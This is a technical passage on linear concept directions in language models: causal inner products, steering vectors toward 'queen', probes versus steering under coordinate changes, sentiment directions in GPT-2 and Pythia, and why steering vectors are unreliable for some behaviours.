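For context vectors, Park and colleagues start from pairs of texts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". The second text must make $W=1$ more likely without changing the probabilities of any separable concept $Z$ given the value of $W$. A vector $\bar\lambda_W$ is the concept's context direction if the difference $\lambda_1-\lambda_0$ is a positive multiple of $\bar\lambda_W$ for every such pair.

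The probing theorem translates these requirements into dot products. Making "queen" more likely relative to "king" means that $\lambda_1-\lambda_0$ has a positive dot product with $\bar\gamma_W$. Leaving "roi" as likely as before relative to "king" means that it has a dot product of zero with $\bar\gamma_Z$. Therefore

$$\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_W > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z = 0 \ \text{ for every separable } Z$$

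The theorem on steering follows in one step. Adding $c\,\bar\lambda_W$ to a context vector leaves the log odds of "roi" against "king" unchanged, because the change is a multiple of $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\bar\gamma_Z$, which is zero. It changes the log odds of "queen" against "king" by a positive multiple of $c$.

With enough other concepts, these conditions determine the steering direction uniquely. Each independent separable concept removes one dimension, so in a space of $d$ dimensions, $d-1$ such concepts leave a single line, and the inequality determines which way to move along it. In LLaMA-2, that would take 4,095 concepts, all separable from gender. Nobody has such a list, so the uniqueness result applies only to an idealized model.

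### Gender and language in two dimensions

In an invented vocabulary of four words, the output direction for gender is (1, 0) and the one for language, from English to French, is (1, 2). If the context vector starts at (0, 0), every word has a score of 0 and a probability of 25 percent.

| Word | Output vector | Score after adding (1, 0) | Score after adding (1, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
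| queen | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| roi | (1, 2) | 1 | 0 |
| reine | (2, 2) | 2 | 1 |

Adding the gender direction itself, (1, 0), raises the probability of a female word from 50 to 73 percent. It also raises the probability of a French word from 50 to 73 percent, because the dot product of (1, 0) with (1, 2) is 1.

A steering vector for gender must be perpendicular to (1, 2), so it must be proportional to (2, −1). Adding half of that vector, (1, −0.5), makes the probability of a female word 73 percent and leaves the probability of a French word at 50 percent. Likewise, the steering vector for language must be perpendicular to (1, 0), so it is proportional to (0, 1). In this space, neither concept's steering vector points the same way as its output direction.

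### Training does not fix angles

The two output directions in the example form an angle of about 63 degrees. This number has no bearing on what the model predicts. Multiply every output vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by $A^{-\top}$, the transpose of its inverse. All dot products stay the same:

$$(A^{-\top}\lambda)\cdot(A\gamma) = \lambda\cdot\gamma$$

With

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1 & -\tfrac12\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

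the gender direction stays at (1, 0), but the language direction moves to (0, 2), and the angle becomes 90 degrees. If the top right entry is 10, the language direction moves to (21, 2) and the angle shrinks to about 5 degrees. All three models assign the same probability to every word in every context. Adding one constant vector to all the output vectors makes no difference either, since it raises all the scores in a given context by the same amount.

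The training objective depends on the vectors only through these probabilities, so it has the same value for every version. Park and colleagues conclude that there is no obvious reason to expect ordinary cosines between concept directions to be meaningful.

If "queen" minus "king" is parallel to "reine" minus "roi", however, the two differences stay parallel after multiplication by $A$. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a converse for two models of the same dimension that give exactly the same probabilities. If the context vectors span the whole space in each model, and the differences between output vectors do too, then an invertible linear map takes the context vectors of one model to those of the other, and another does the same for the differences between output vectors. Under suitable conditions, properties such as parallel differences therefore hold in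 all models with the same predictions or in none of them. Two models trained separately never agree exactly, so the theorem describes a limiting case.

### The causal inner product

Since training leaves the angles open, Park and colleagues choose them by a rule: causally separable concepts should be perpendicular. An inner product generalizes the dot product by placing a symmetric matrix $M$ between the two vectors,

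$$\langle u, v\rangle = u^\top M v$$

where $M$ must give every nonzero vector a positive squared length. A causal inner product is one for which $\langle\bar\gamma_W,\bar\gamma_Z\rangle=0$ whenever $W$ and $Z$ are separable. In the example, one such matrix is

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}2 & -1\\ -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

It takes the language direction (1, 2) to the steering vector for language, (0, 1), and the gender direction (1, 0) to the steering vector for gender, (2, −1). The dot product of the language steering vector with the gender direction is zero, as required.

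This always happens because the vector $M\bar\gamma_W$ has a positive dot product with $\bar\gamma_W$ and a dot product of zero with every separable $\bar\gamma_Z$, which are the conditions for the steering direction. A causal inner product can therefore be used to turn word pairs into steering vectors, which is useful because pairs of texts that differ in only one concept are hard to find.

The change of coordinates that made gender and language perpendicular also moves the steering vector (2, −1) to (2, 0), which is parallel to the gender direction (1, 0). In those coordinates, the ordinary dot product is a causal inner product, and the same direction can be used both to measure gender and to change it.

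### Estimating it from the vocabulary

Measuring thousands of concept directions and solving for $M$ is impractical, so Park and colleagues assume that the values of separable concepts are independent for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary. For example, knowing that the token is French should not help predict whether it refers to a man or a woman. The assumption concerns the vocabulary, where every token counts once, because these concepts may well be correlated in everyday text.

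More precisely, $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\gamma$ and $\bar\lambda_Z\cdot\gamma$ should be uncorrelated. Substituting $\bar\lambda_W=M\bar\gamma_W$ gives

$$\bar\gamma_W^\top\, M\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)\,M\,\bar\gamma_Z = 0$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the output vectors, which records how much each coordinate varies across the vocabulary and how the coordinates vary together. If $M$ is the inverse of this matrix, two of the three factors cancel and the equation reduces to the definition of a causal inner product. So the estimate is

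$$M = \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}$$

The four-word vocabulary has

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)=\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}4 & -2\\ -2 & 2\end{pmatrix}$$

The inverse is exactly twice the matrix used above, because all four combinations of gender and language are equally common. Without "reine", the same calculation gives a 60-degree angle between gender and language, and the estimated steering vector for gender becomes proportional to (4, −1), which also raises French. LLaMA-2 has gaps of this sort in its vocabulary, such as "princess", which it splits into "prin" and "cess".

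Park and colleagues check the assumption by plotting $\bar\lambda_W\cdot\gamma$ against $\bar\lambda_Z\cdot\gamma$ for all 32,000 tokens. Gender and English⇒French are uncorrelated, while two changes of verb form are correlated. With this choice of $M$, however, the covariance of the two quantities equals $\bar\gamma_W^\top\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\bar\gamma_Z$, the inner product of the two concepts, so the plot adds no evidence beyond the measured angle.

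### What remains free

A symmetric matrix of size $d$ contains $d(d+1)/2$ independent numbers. Making $d$ concepts perpendicular to one another imposes $d(d-1)/2$ conditions, so $d$ numbers remain free. They correspond to the lengths of the $d$ concept directions. In the example, every matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}2a & -a\\ -a & b\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{with } a>0,\ b>a/2$$

is a causal inner product, and every one of them gives the same steering direction for gender.

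The free numbers do affect the angles between concepts that overlap. Going from "king" to "reine" changes both gender and language, by (2, 2). The angle between this change and the gender direction is 45 degrees when $a=b=1$ and 72 degrees when $a=1$ and $b=5$. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing among these matrices, and they use the inverse covariance because it has a simple formula.

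There is something to be said for that choice. If a matrix $A$ changes the output vectors, their covariance becomes $A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top$, and the two changes cancel:

$$(A\bar\gamma_W)^\top\big(A\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)A^\top\big)^{-1}(A\bar\gamma_Z)=\bar\gamma_W^\top\,\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\bar\gamma_Z$$

With this formula, all versions of a model that assign the same probabilities give the same angles. Weighting tokens in the covariance by their frequency in text would also achieve this, so the property doesn't uniquely determine the formula.

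An exact causal inner product may not exist. No inner product allows more than $d$ mutually perpendicular directions in $d$ dimensions. If a model stores more mutually separable concepts than it has dimensions, as in the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, some of them cannot be perpendicular to each other.

### Twenty-seven concepts in LLaMA-2

The experiments use 641 word pairs covering 27 concepts. Many concepts are grammatical, such as verb endings, plurals and comparatives, and most of those pairs come from BATS, the analogy test set. Others are male⇒female, country⇒capital, lower⇒upper (capitalization), four pairs of languages, and frequent⇒infrequent, which pairs synonyms such as "bad" and "terrible". ChatGPT supplied the pairs for eight concepts. Plurals have 63 pairs, male⇒female has 11, and pronoun⇒possessive ("he", "his") has 4.

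Park and colleagues test whether a concept has an output direction by holding out one word pair at a time. They average the differences of the remaining pairs and project the held-out difference onto that average, using the estimated causal inner product. For comparison, they also project the differences of 100,000 random word pairs.

Holding the tested pair out of the average matters when there are so few pairs. If the differences of $n$ pairs were equally long and all perpendicular to one another, they would share no direction, but each would still have a cosine of $1/\sqrt n$ with the average of all $n$ because it contributes to that average. This cosine is 0.30 for 11 pairs and 0.5 for 4.

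In 26 of the 27 concepts, the true pairs align with the average much more than the random pairs do. The exception is thing⇒part, with pairs such as "bus" and "seats", which Park and colleagues report does not seem to have a linear representation. They do not explain why, but one plausible reason is that parts have little in common. The thing⇒color pairs, such as "ant" and "black", do align, but their second words are all colors, and a cluster of color words would be enough to produce a shared direction.

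This weakness extends beyond colors. The experiment uses random pairs as its baseline, which are easier to beat than the shuffled pairs of Fournier and colleagues. It is therefore evidence for a common direction from one group of words to the other, but it does not show that the model pairs each word with its proper counterpart.

Thing⇒color also fits the definition of a concept poorly. "King" and "queen" differ in one property and share the rest, but "ant" and "black" have no comparable set of shared properties.

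### Angles between the concepts

Most pairs of concepts are nearly perpendicular under the estimated inner product. This alone is weak evidence, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* adds that whitening, which the inverse covariance performs, makes even unrelated directions nearly perpendicular.

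Among the exceptions, ten changes of verb form overlap with one another, and so do the language pairs. English⇒French has a large inner product with French⇒German and French⇒Spanish, but is nearly perpendicular to German⇒Spanish. This is the kind of pattern we would see if the four languages occupied regions whose centers were equally far apart in independent directions. Two changes that share one language would then have a cosine of 0.5 in absolute value, and two that share none would have a cosine of 0.

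Capitalization also overlaps with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. Park and colleagues suggest that this reflects spelling rules, since German capitalizes all nouns, while French and Spanish have conventions similar to each other. A simpler explanation is that some of the word pairs change both language and capitalization. Going from "April" to "avril" removes a capital letter, and going from "ami" to "Freund" adds one, so the average of these pairs can contain some of both concepts.

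Surprisingly, the ordinary dot product also makes most separable concepts nearly perpendicular in LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues speculate that the starting values or some side effect of training spread the output vectors roughly evenly. The causal inner product, which uses the inverse covariance, still improves on the dot product by greatly reducing the overlap of frequent⇒infrequent with separable concepts and by bringing out the relation between the language pairs that share French. In Gemma-2B, a smaller model from Google, only the causal inner product reflects the relations between concepts.

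### Reading French and steering toward "queen"

According to the probing theorem, the French⇒Spanish direction, computed from 35 word pairs, should separate French contexts from Spanish ones. Park and colleagues collected 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia and took the dot product of each context vector with this direction. The values are mostly negative for French and mostly positive for Spanish, even though the probe was not trained on labeled contexts. The gender direction does not separate the two languages.

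Steering adds a concept's output direction, multiplied by the inverse covariance and scaled by up to 0.4, to the context vector. The contexts are 15 unfinished sentences from ChatGPT that LLaMA-2 would most likely complete with "king". Adding the gender vector raises the odds of "queen" relative to "king" and leaves the odds of "King" relative to "king" nearly unchanged. The capitalization vector raises the odds of "King" and leaves those of "queen" nearly unchanged, and the French⇒Spanish vector changes neither.

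The most likely next words after "Long live the" show the gender vector at work:

| Multiple of the gender vector | Most likely word | Second | Rank of "king" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | king | King | 1 |
| 0.1 | Queen | queen | 3 |
| 0.2 | queen | Queen | 5 |
| 0.3 | queen | Queen | below 5 |
| 0.4 | queen | Queen | below 5 |

"Queen" is ahead at 0.1 and "queen" is ahead at 0.2, which departs from the theory. The two words differ only in capitalization, so a perfect gender vector would leave the odds between them unchanged. This vector must also affect capitalization a little, at least in this context.

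The results are less clear for other sentences. After "The prince matured and eventually became the", "queen" is the most likely next word only at 0.3. At 0.2, the most likely token is "em", the beginning of "emperor". After "In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a", "queen" is never the most likely word, and at 0.3 and 0.4 the most likely word is "woman".

### Better odds, lower probability

The steering theorem covers the odds between two words but not the rest of the vocabulary. Suppose the four-word example also contains "the", with the output vector (2, −1), and all five words start at 20 percent. Adding the gender steering vector (1, −0.5) still makes "queen" 2.7 times as likely as "king". But it also raises the score of "the" by 2.5, which increases the probability of "the" to 62 percent and reduces that of "queen" to 14 percent.

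Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, make this criticism of the 2024 experiments, which three of the four had carried out themselves. They also object to the common practice of adding a probe's weights directly to a context vector, which they call a "type mismatch". Their alternative, dual steering, considers the average output vector, with each token weighted by its current probability, and shifts that average along the probe direction $\beta$. For a small step of size $\varepsilon$, the required change in the context vector solves

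$$\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma\mid\lambda)\,\Delta\lambda = \varepsilon\,\beta$$

The covariance in dual steering weights each token by its current probability. If all tokens are equally likely, it equals the covariance in the 2024 paper, and the first step of dual steering uses the earlier steering vector. In real contexts, a few tokens are much more likely than the rest, so dual steering recomputes the covariance at every step.

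Park, Nief and colleagues prove that, among all context vectors with a given probe score, dual steering finds the one whose probabilities differ least from the original ones, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The method works poorly when a model gives nearly all its probability to words such as "father" and "uncle", because the covariance then contains no variation toward "mother". Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix solves this in practice.

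In Gemma-3-4B and the image–text model MetaCLIP-2, dual steering preserved unrelated properties better than adding the probe vector directly. In one example, the context ended in "what it costs US taxpayers to build and", and the goal was to change the next verb to the third person. Dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates", while direct addition shifted probability to the word "to" partway through. The baseline omits the inverse covariance used in the 2024 vector, so the comparison does not measure how much dual steering improves on that vector.

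### Words of several tokens and earlier layers

The definitions apply only to pairs in which both words are single tokens. Even a single token may not correspond to one word. "Est" is French for "east", but in LLaMA-2 it is also the first token of "estuary" and "estrange". The token has one output vector for all these uses, much as "bank" has one word2vec vector for both its senses. Park and colleagues could drop words that split into several tokens, but they had no remedy for tokens with several uses, which add noise to the averages.

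Single-token words are also rare, making up less than 1 percent of the entries in Open Multilingual WordNet, a dictionary database, for most of the models that Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) examined in *Frame Representation Hypothesis*. The paper proposes representing a word by the ordered sequence of its tokens' output vectors, called a frame. Order matters because the same tokens can form different words. In Gemma 2, "ad" followed by "mit" is "admit", while "mit" followed by "ad" is "mitad", Spanish for "half". The average of the two vectors is the same for both words.

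To compare two words, they match the first token with the first, the second with the second, and so on, using the causal inner product:

$$\rho(A,B)=\frac{\sum_j a_j^\top M\,b_j}{\sqrt{k_1k_2}}$$

Here $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of tokens in the two words, and the sum stops at the end of the shorter word. A concept frame is the frame closest on average to a set of words with a common meaning. The difference between two concept frames, such as those for "woman" and "man", replaces a concept direction.

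The evidence for this hypothesis is weaker than it looks. Valois and colleagues find that more than 99 percent of words have linearly independent token vectors, which a frame requires, but three or four vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always independent. They also find that words project positively onto the concept frames of their own meanings, while random frames do not. But each word helps determine its concept frame, so some positive projection is automatic, as in the calculation for pairs that are not held out.

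Valois and colleagues also use the frames to guide text generation. At each step, the program takes the model's $k$ most likely tokens and keeps the one that best matches the target concept. In Llama 3.1 70B, guidance toward "woman" and away from "man" counteracted a drift in the opposite direction, and the effect grew with $k$. This procedure only selects among likely tokens, so it does not test whether adding a vector changes one concept without changing others.

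The restriction to the final layer is harder to remove. The proofs rely on the softmax formula, which applies to the context vector just before the output. These models are transformers, a type of network that computes a set of vectors at each layer, and no similar formula connects the earlier vectors to the next word. Yet Lee and colleagues find that studies usually report the most accurate probes and the most effective steering in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, both worked best at layer 15. It is an open problem why linear structure should be clearest where the theorems do not apply. Researchers who work in those layers usually estimate directions from whole texts instead of word pairs.

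### Probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object

The inverse covariance is needed because a probe and a steering vector transform differently under a change of coordinates. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) base a general argument on this difference in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*. Suppose a matrix $A$ changes every representation $h$ to $Ah$. A steering vector $v$ is a displacement from one representation to another, so it changes to $Av$. A probe $w$ assigns a number to each representation, and it must change to $A^{-\top}w$ to keep those numbers the same. Both are lists of numbers of the same length, so it is easy to treat them as interchangeable.

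Yao and colleagues prove that no rule can convert probes into steering vectors consistently under all invertible changes of coordinates, except the useless rule that always returns zero. Two dimensions are enough to see why. Take the probe (1, 0), which reads the first coordinate, and suppose that a rule turns it into the vector $(a, b)$. Now change coordinates by

$$(x, y)\mapsto(x,\ cx+ky), \qquad k\neq 0$$

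The first coordinate stays the same, so the probe is still $(1, 0)$, and the rule must still return $(a, b)$. But the change takes $(a, b)$ to $(a, ca+kb)$. These two vectors are equal for every $c$ and every nonzero $k$ only if $a$ and $b$ are both zero.

Converting a probe into a vector requires choosing an inner product. If researchers use the ordinary dot product, the conversion is consistent only under coordinate changes that preserve lengths, such as rotations. If only the vector's direction matters, the conversion is also consistent under uniform rescaling. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), for example, uses the same unit vector as a probe and as a steering vector. On Yao and colleagues' view, this is legitimate if the choice of geometry is part of the claim.

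They ask researchers to state which changes of coordinates a result survives, and they sort common measurements accordingly:

| Changes allowed | What stays the same |
|---|---|
| Any invertible linear map, plus a shift | Whether differences are parallel, the dimension of a subspace |
| Rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling, plus a shift | Angles and cosines between directions |
| Rotations, reflections, plus a shift | Lengths, distances, the size of a steering vector |

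The results on LLaMA-2 do well by this standard. Parallel differences stay parallel under any invertible map. The angles and the steering results also stay the same if one recomputes the covariance after the change, because the inner product then changes along with the vectors. Yao and colleagues credit Park and colleagues with making the geometry explicit, so the dispute over perpendicular concepts becomes a question of which inner product to use.

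Other analyses are less reliable. A transformer's attention mechanism weights earlier tokens using dot products between "query" and "key" vectors. As in the final layer, multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves these dot products unchanged, but it can change the cosines between keys. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory, uses these cosines to choose which stored keys to delete, so it could delete the keys of different tokens in two models that compute exactly the same function. Many transformers rotate queries and keys to encode word order, which rules out most of these matrices, but Yao and colleagues show that enough remain to change the cosines.

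Yao and colleagues accept the objection that training produces one particular set of numbers, and that the angles among them are facts about the resulting model. But they reply that anyone who draws a more general conclusion from these angles must show that they recur when the model is retrained from different random starting values, which researchers rarely do.

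## Sentiment as a direction inside language models

Few word pairs differ only in sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is. "Incredible" and "horrible", for example, differ in other ways too. Context also matters, since "not too bad, actually" is positive even though it contains a negative word. Researchers therefore estimate the direction from contrasting texts, using vectors from a model's inner layers, where the model has already combined each word with its context. The final-layer theorem on steering does not apply to these layers, so only experiments can show whether a direction that can be used to measure sentiment can also be used to change it.

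### Four estimates of one direction

Suppose a researcher has positive and negative texts that otherwise resemble each other, and records one vector $h$ per text at a chosen layer. If $\bar h_+$ and $\bar h_-$ are the averages of the two classes, the simplest estimate is the difference of means:

$$d=\bar h_+-\bar h_-$$

The texts do not have to come in pairs, but any other consistent difference between the two sets, such as topic or length, also contributes to $d$.

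Logistic regression trains a linear probe and takes its weights $w$ as the direction:

$$P(\text{positive}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

If the vectors of each class are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the best weights are proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}d$. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives less weight to directions in which texts of the same class vary a lot.

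The first principal component ignores the labels. It is the line along which all the vectors, positive and negative together, vary most. With equally many texts in each class, their overall covariance is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(h)=\Sigma+\tfrac14\,dd^\top$$

so this method finds sentiment only if the gap between the classes outweighs the other variation.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed, uses the model's output. It takes two texts of opposite sentiment with vectors $h$ and $h'$, and replaces the component of $h$ along a unit vector $\theta$ with that of $h'$:

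$$h_{\text{new}}=h+(\theta\cdot h'-\theta\cdot h)\,\theta$$

Training adjusts $\theta$ until this swap moves the model's prediction as far as possible toward the answer that fits the other text.

A small invented example shows how far the first three estimates can diverge. Let

$$d=(2,0),\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The second coordinate has the same average in both classes, but within each class it tends to rise and fall with the first.

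| Method | Direction | Angle to $d$ | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | (1, 0) | 0° | 2.0 |
| Logistic regression | (2, −1) | 27° | 2.8 |
| First principal component | (1, 1) | 45° | 0.9 |

Separation is the distance between the class averages along the direction, divided by the standard deviation within a class. The probe does best because subtracting the second coordinate cancels some of the variation in the first. The principal component follows the overall spread and does worst. All three directions would be the same if the texts within a class varied equally in every direction.

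Better separation does not make $w$ a better steering vector. Adding $d$ moves the average negative text exactly onto the average positive one, which no multiple of $w$ does here. In Yao and colleagues' terms, $d$ is a displacement and $w$ is a probe, so there is no reason to expect them to be parallel.

### Giving every pair the same weight

When the texts come in pairs, the pairs with the longest difference vectors influence the difference of means most. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) presents SAND ("sum of activation-based normalized differences"), a method that scales each difference to length 1 before adding them up.

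They derive it from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions. The density at a unit vector $u$ is

$$f(u)=c(\kappa)\,e^{\kappa\,\mu\cdot u}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean direction, also of length 1, and $\kappa>0$ determines how tightly the directions cluster around it. If the scaled differences $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are independent draws from this distribution, the logarithm of their joint density is

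$$n\log c(\kappa)+\kappa\,\mu\cdot\sum_{i=1}^n u_i$$

Only the dot product depends on $\mu$. A unit vector has its largest dot product with a fixed vector when the two point the same way, so the maximum-likelihood estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i u_i}{\left\|\sum_i u_i\right\|}$$

whatever the value of $\kappa$.

For the differences (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 4), the difference of means points along (2, 4), while SAND points along (2, 1). Scaling the differences to equal length helps if the long one comes from an odd pair of texts, but hurts if short differences are mostly noise, because they then count as much as the rest.

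The choice between SAND and the difference of means seems to matter little in practice. Nguyen and Leng tested both on truthfulness and utility (which of two situations is preferable) in LLaMA-2 chat models, and the resulting directions were nearly the same. They suspect this is because transformer vectors lie in a narrow cone. A simpler explanation is that the individual differences have similar lengths, as Braun (2025) found for 36 other data sets in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*.

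The principal component was further away. Replacing it with SAND raised average accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from 60.7 to 62.3 percent, but this does not show any advantage over a plain difference of means. In steering tests with word pairs, the principal component made "queen" and capital letters less likely when it should have made them more likely. The sign of a principal component is arbitrary, which may explain both errors, but not why the French⇒Spanish component also affected capitalization.

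### What removing, swapping and adding can show

Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues trained probes on LLaMA models of several sizes in *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*. In *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, Du, Shi and colleagues (2026) cite this work as showing that linear classifiers can decode sentiment across layers and model sizes. These results show where sentiment information is available, but researchers have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses that information.

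A hypothetical model represents each text as the vector $(s, s, 0)$, with $s=1$ for positive texts and $s=-1$ for negative ones. The next layer adds the first and third coordinates and ignores the second.

| Coordinate | Probe | Effect of removing it | Effect of swapping it | Effect of adding to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Always right | Output loses sentiment | Output flips | Output shifts |
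| Second | Always right | None | None | None |
| Third | Chance | None | None | Output shifts |

A probe on the second coordinate classifies perfectly, but the model never uses that coordinate. The third coordinate contains no information about any text, yet adding to it steers the model's output.

Removing a direction, or "ablating" it, tests whether the model depends on that component for a task. Damage of any kind can lower performance, so the test needs random directions for comparison. It can also miss a real dependence, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for what was removed. "Activation patching" replaces a value with one that the model computed for another real text, and tests whether this is enough to change the answer. Adding a vector shows that the direction can control the output, but the resulting activation may be one that no text would produce.

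Swaps can also mislead when a method such as DAS chooses the direction. In the toy model, the best direction by DAS's standard is (2, 1, 1), scaled to length 1. Swapping along it turns the negative vector (−1, −1, 0) into (1, 0, 1). The output is then 2, while the positive text gives 1. The swap has moved unused information from the second coordinate into the third, where the next layer can use it.

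### A sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia

The classic study of sentiment is *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), by Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues. They applied all of these tests to GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They estimated the direction from artificial reviews such as "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it", followed by a prompt for a conclusion about the movie. In each review, the adjective and verb were either both positive or both negative.

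In the first layer of GPT-2 small, the difference of means had a cosine of 0.99 with logistic regression, 0.95 with the first principal component, 0.87 with DAS and 0.83 with k-means, which splits the vectors into two clusters without labels and subtracts the cluster centers. No method had a cosine above 0.03 with a random direction. The close match with logistic regression is to be expected if the regression starts from zero weights and has equally many examples of each class, because its first training step then points exactly along the difference of means, and a few dozen adjectives provide little information to correct that direction.

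The direction also tracked sentiment in ordinary web text. Tigges and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label words at the extremes of the direction, and 78 to 89 percent of the labels matched the direction, depending on the method. A word's projection onto the direction also depended on context. In 27 phrases with a negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the projection of the negated word usually changed sign between the first and tenth layers.

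The swapping test used Pythia-1.4B and paired texts of opposite sentiment. Some were artificial reviews with new adjectives. Others were phrases from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of movie-review sentences labeled by people, and only phrases that the model classified correctly were included. In the table, a shift of 100 percent means that the log odds between a positive and a negative answer moved all the way to their value for the other text.

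| Direction | Shift, artificial | Flipped, artificial | Shift, Treebank | Flipped, Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 110% | 100% | 47% | 54% |
| Difference of means | 74% | 82% | 28% | 17% |
| Logistic regression | 71% | 86% | 31% | 17% |
| K-means | 67% | 73% | 22% | 15% |
| First principal component | 63% | 73% | 18% | 12% |
| Random | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1% |

These are the best results over all layers, which makes every method look better. The comparison with a random direction still clearly shows that the component affects the answer. It is much less clear that the component accounts for most of the model's handling of real reviews, since the simple estimates flipped fewer than one answer in five.

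DAS did far better, but its shift of 110 percent may be a sign of the problem in the toy model. Its success on the Treebank shows that it did not merely fit the artificial reviews. This doesn't rule out the problem, because a pathway that is active only during swaps would be part of the model's weights and could work on the Treebank too. Tigges and colleagues warn that DAS may push vectors outside their normal range, and they include the simpler methods as a check.

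They also let DAS swap two or three dimensions instead of one. The share of flipped Treebank answers fell from 54 percent with one dimension to 49 percent with two and 39 percent with three, probably because the extra dimensions fitted peculiarities of the artificial reviews. A single direction therefore transferred better between the data sets, but this does not show that sentiment has only one dimension.

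Adding increasingly negative multiples of the sentiment direction also made GPT-2 small continue an enthusiastic review in increasingly negative terms, and the text stayed fairly coherent.

### Sentiment stored at commas and names

Tigges and colleagues ran the removal test on Treebank reviews that contained a comma and that Pythia-2.8B classified correctly. Removing the DAS direction from every token at every layer lowered accuracy from 100 to 62 percent. Chance is 50 percent, so the model lost 76 percent of its advantage over guessing. Removing random directions changed the results by less than 1 percent.

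Removing the sentiment direction only at commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, nearly half of the full effect, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. The share is smaller when measured by log odds, which fell by 18 percent, compared with 71 percent for the full effect. Replacing each comma's entire vector with an average comma vector lowered accuracy by 19 points, only one more than removing the direction. For this task, almost all the useful information in the commas seems to lie along the sentiment direction.

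A second experiment used stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict whether the person named at the end feels "excited" or "nervous". Tigges and colleagues swapped values between stories with opposite preferences, while holding fixed which tokens the model attended to. The log odds of the right answer fell by 75 percent when they swapped the values for the whole phrase about a preference, by 38 percent when they swapped only those for the words before the comma, and by 37 percent when they swapped only those for the commas.

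The model relied more on punctuation when irrelevant sentences followed each preference. Swapping the period had 0.29 times the effect of swapping the phrase when nothing came in between, and 1.15 times the effect after 22 irrelevant tokens. The model also copied sentiment to the repeated name near the end of the story and to the last "movie" in the artificial reviews. Tigges and colleagues call this pattern "summarization". Because of it, a test that examines only the emotional words will miss part of what the model uses.

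### When adding the vector fails

Researchers soon used steering to control more than sentiment. Nina Panickssery and colleagues developed contrastive activation addition, which averages the differences between a model's activations on hundreds of pairs of contrasting prompts and adds the result to its activations during generation. In 2024 Tan and colleagues found that the method worked well for some behaviors and badly for others.

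Braun investigated why in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. One set tests whether the model prefers $10 now to $100 in a week. For each behavior, Braun took 250 questions, appended either the answer matching the behavior or the opposite one, and recorded the vectors at layer 13. The steering vector was the average difference between the vectors for matching and opposite answers. Braun then added it while the model processed 500 new questions and measured the change in the log odds of the matching answer.

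The average effect was positive, but about a third of the questions shifted in the wrong direction. This share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across individual data sets.

Two geometric measures predicted which behaviors would be hard to steer. One is the average cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. The other is how well the two classes separate along that vector, measured as in the example with three estimates. Both had statistically significant rank correlations with the size of the effect and with the share of questions that shifted the wrong way. Braun et al. first reported these predictors in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025).

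Braun's measurements of length can be used to estimate the angles between the individual differences and their mean, the steering vector. On average, the differences were about twice as long as the steering vector in the most steerable data sets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. Their projections onto the steering vector average exactly its length. If the differences are about equally long, the average cosine is therefore about 1/2 in the most steerable data sets and below 1/4 in the least steerable, which corresponds to angles of about 60 degrees and more than 75 degrees.

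Part of the correlation with effect size comes from how the steering vectors were made and applied. Differences that point in different directions partly cancel, which leaves a shorter vector, and Braun added the vectors without rescaling them. A shorter vector should have a smaller effect, but its length does not explain shifts in the wrong direction, so the correlation with those shifts is the better evidence.

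Rewording the training prompts did not help. Seven kinds of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples, produced vectors with pairwise cosine similarities as low as 0.07. No kind was consistently best, and behaviors that were hard to steer with one kind were usually hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that a single added vector is too simple for some behaviors.

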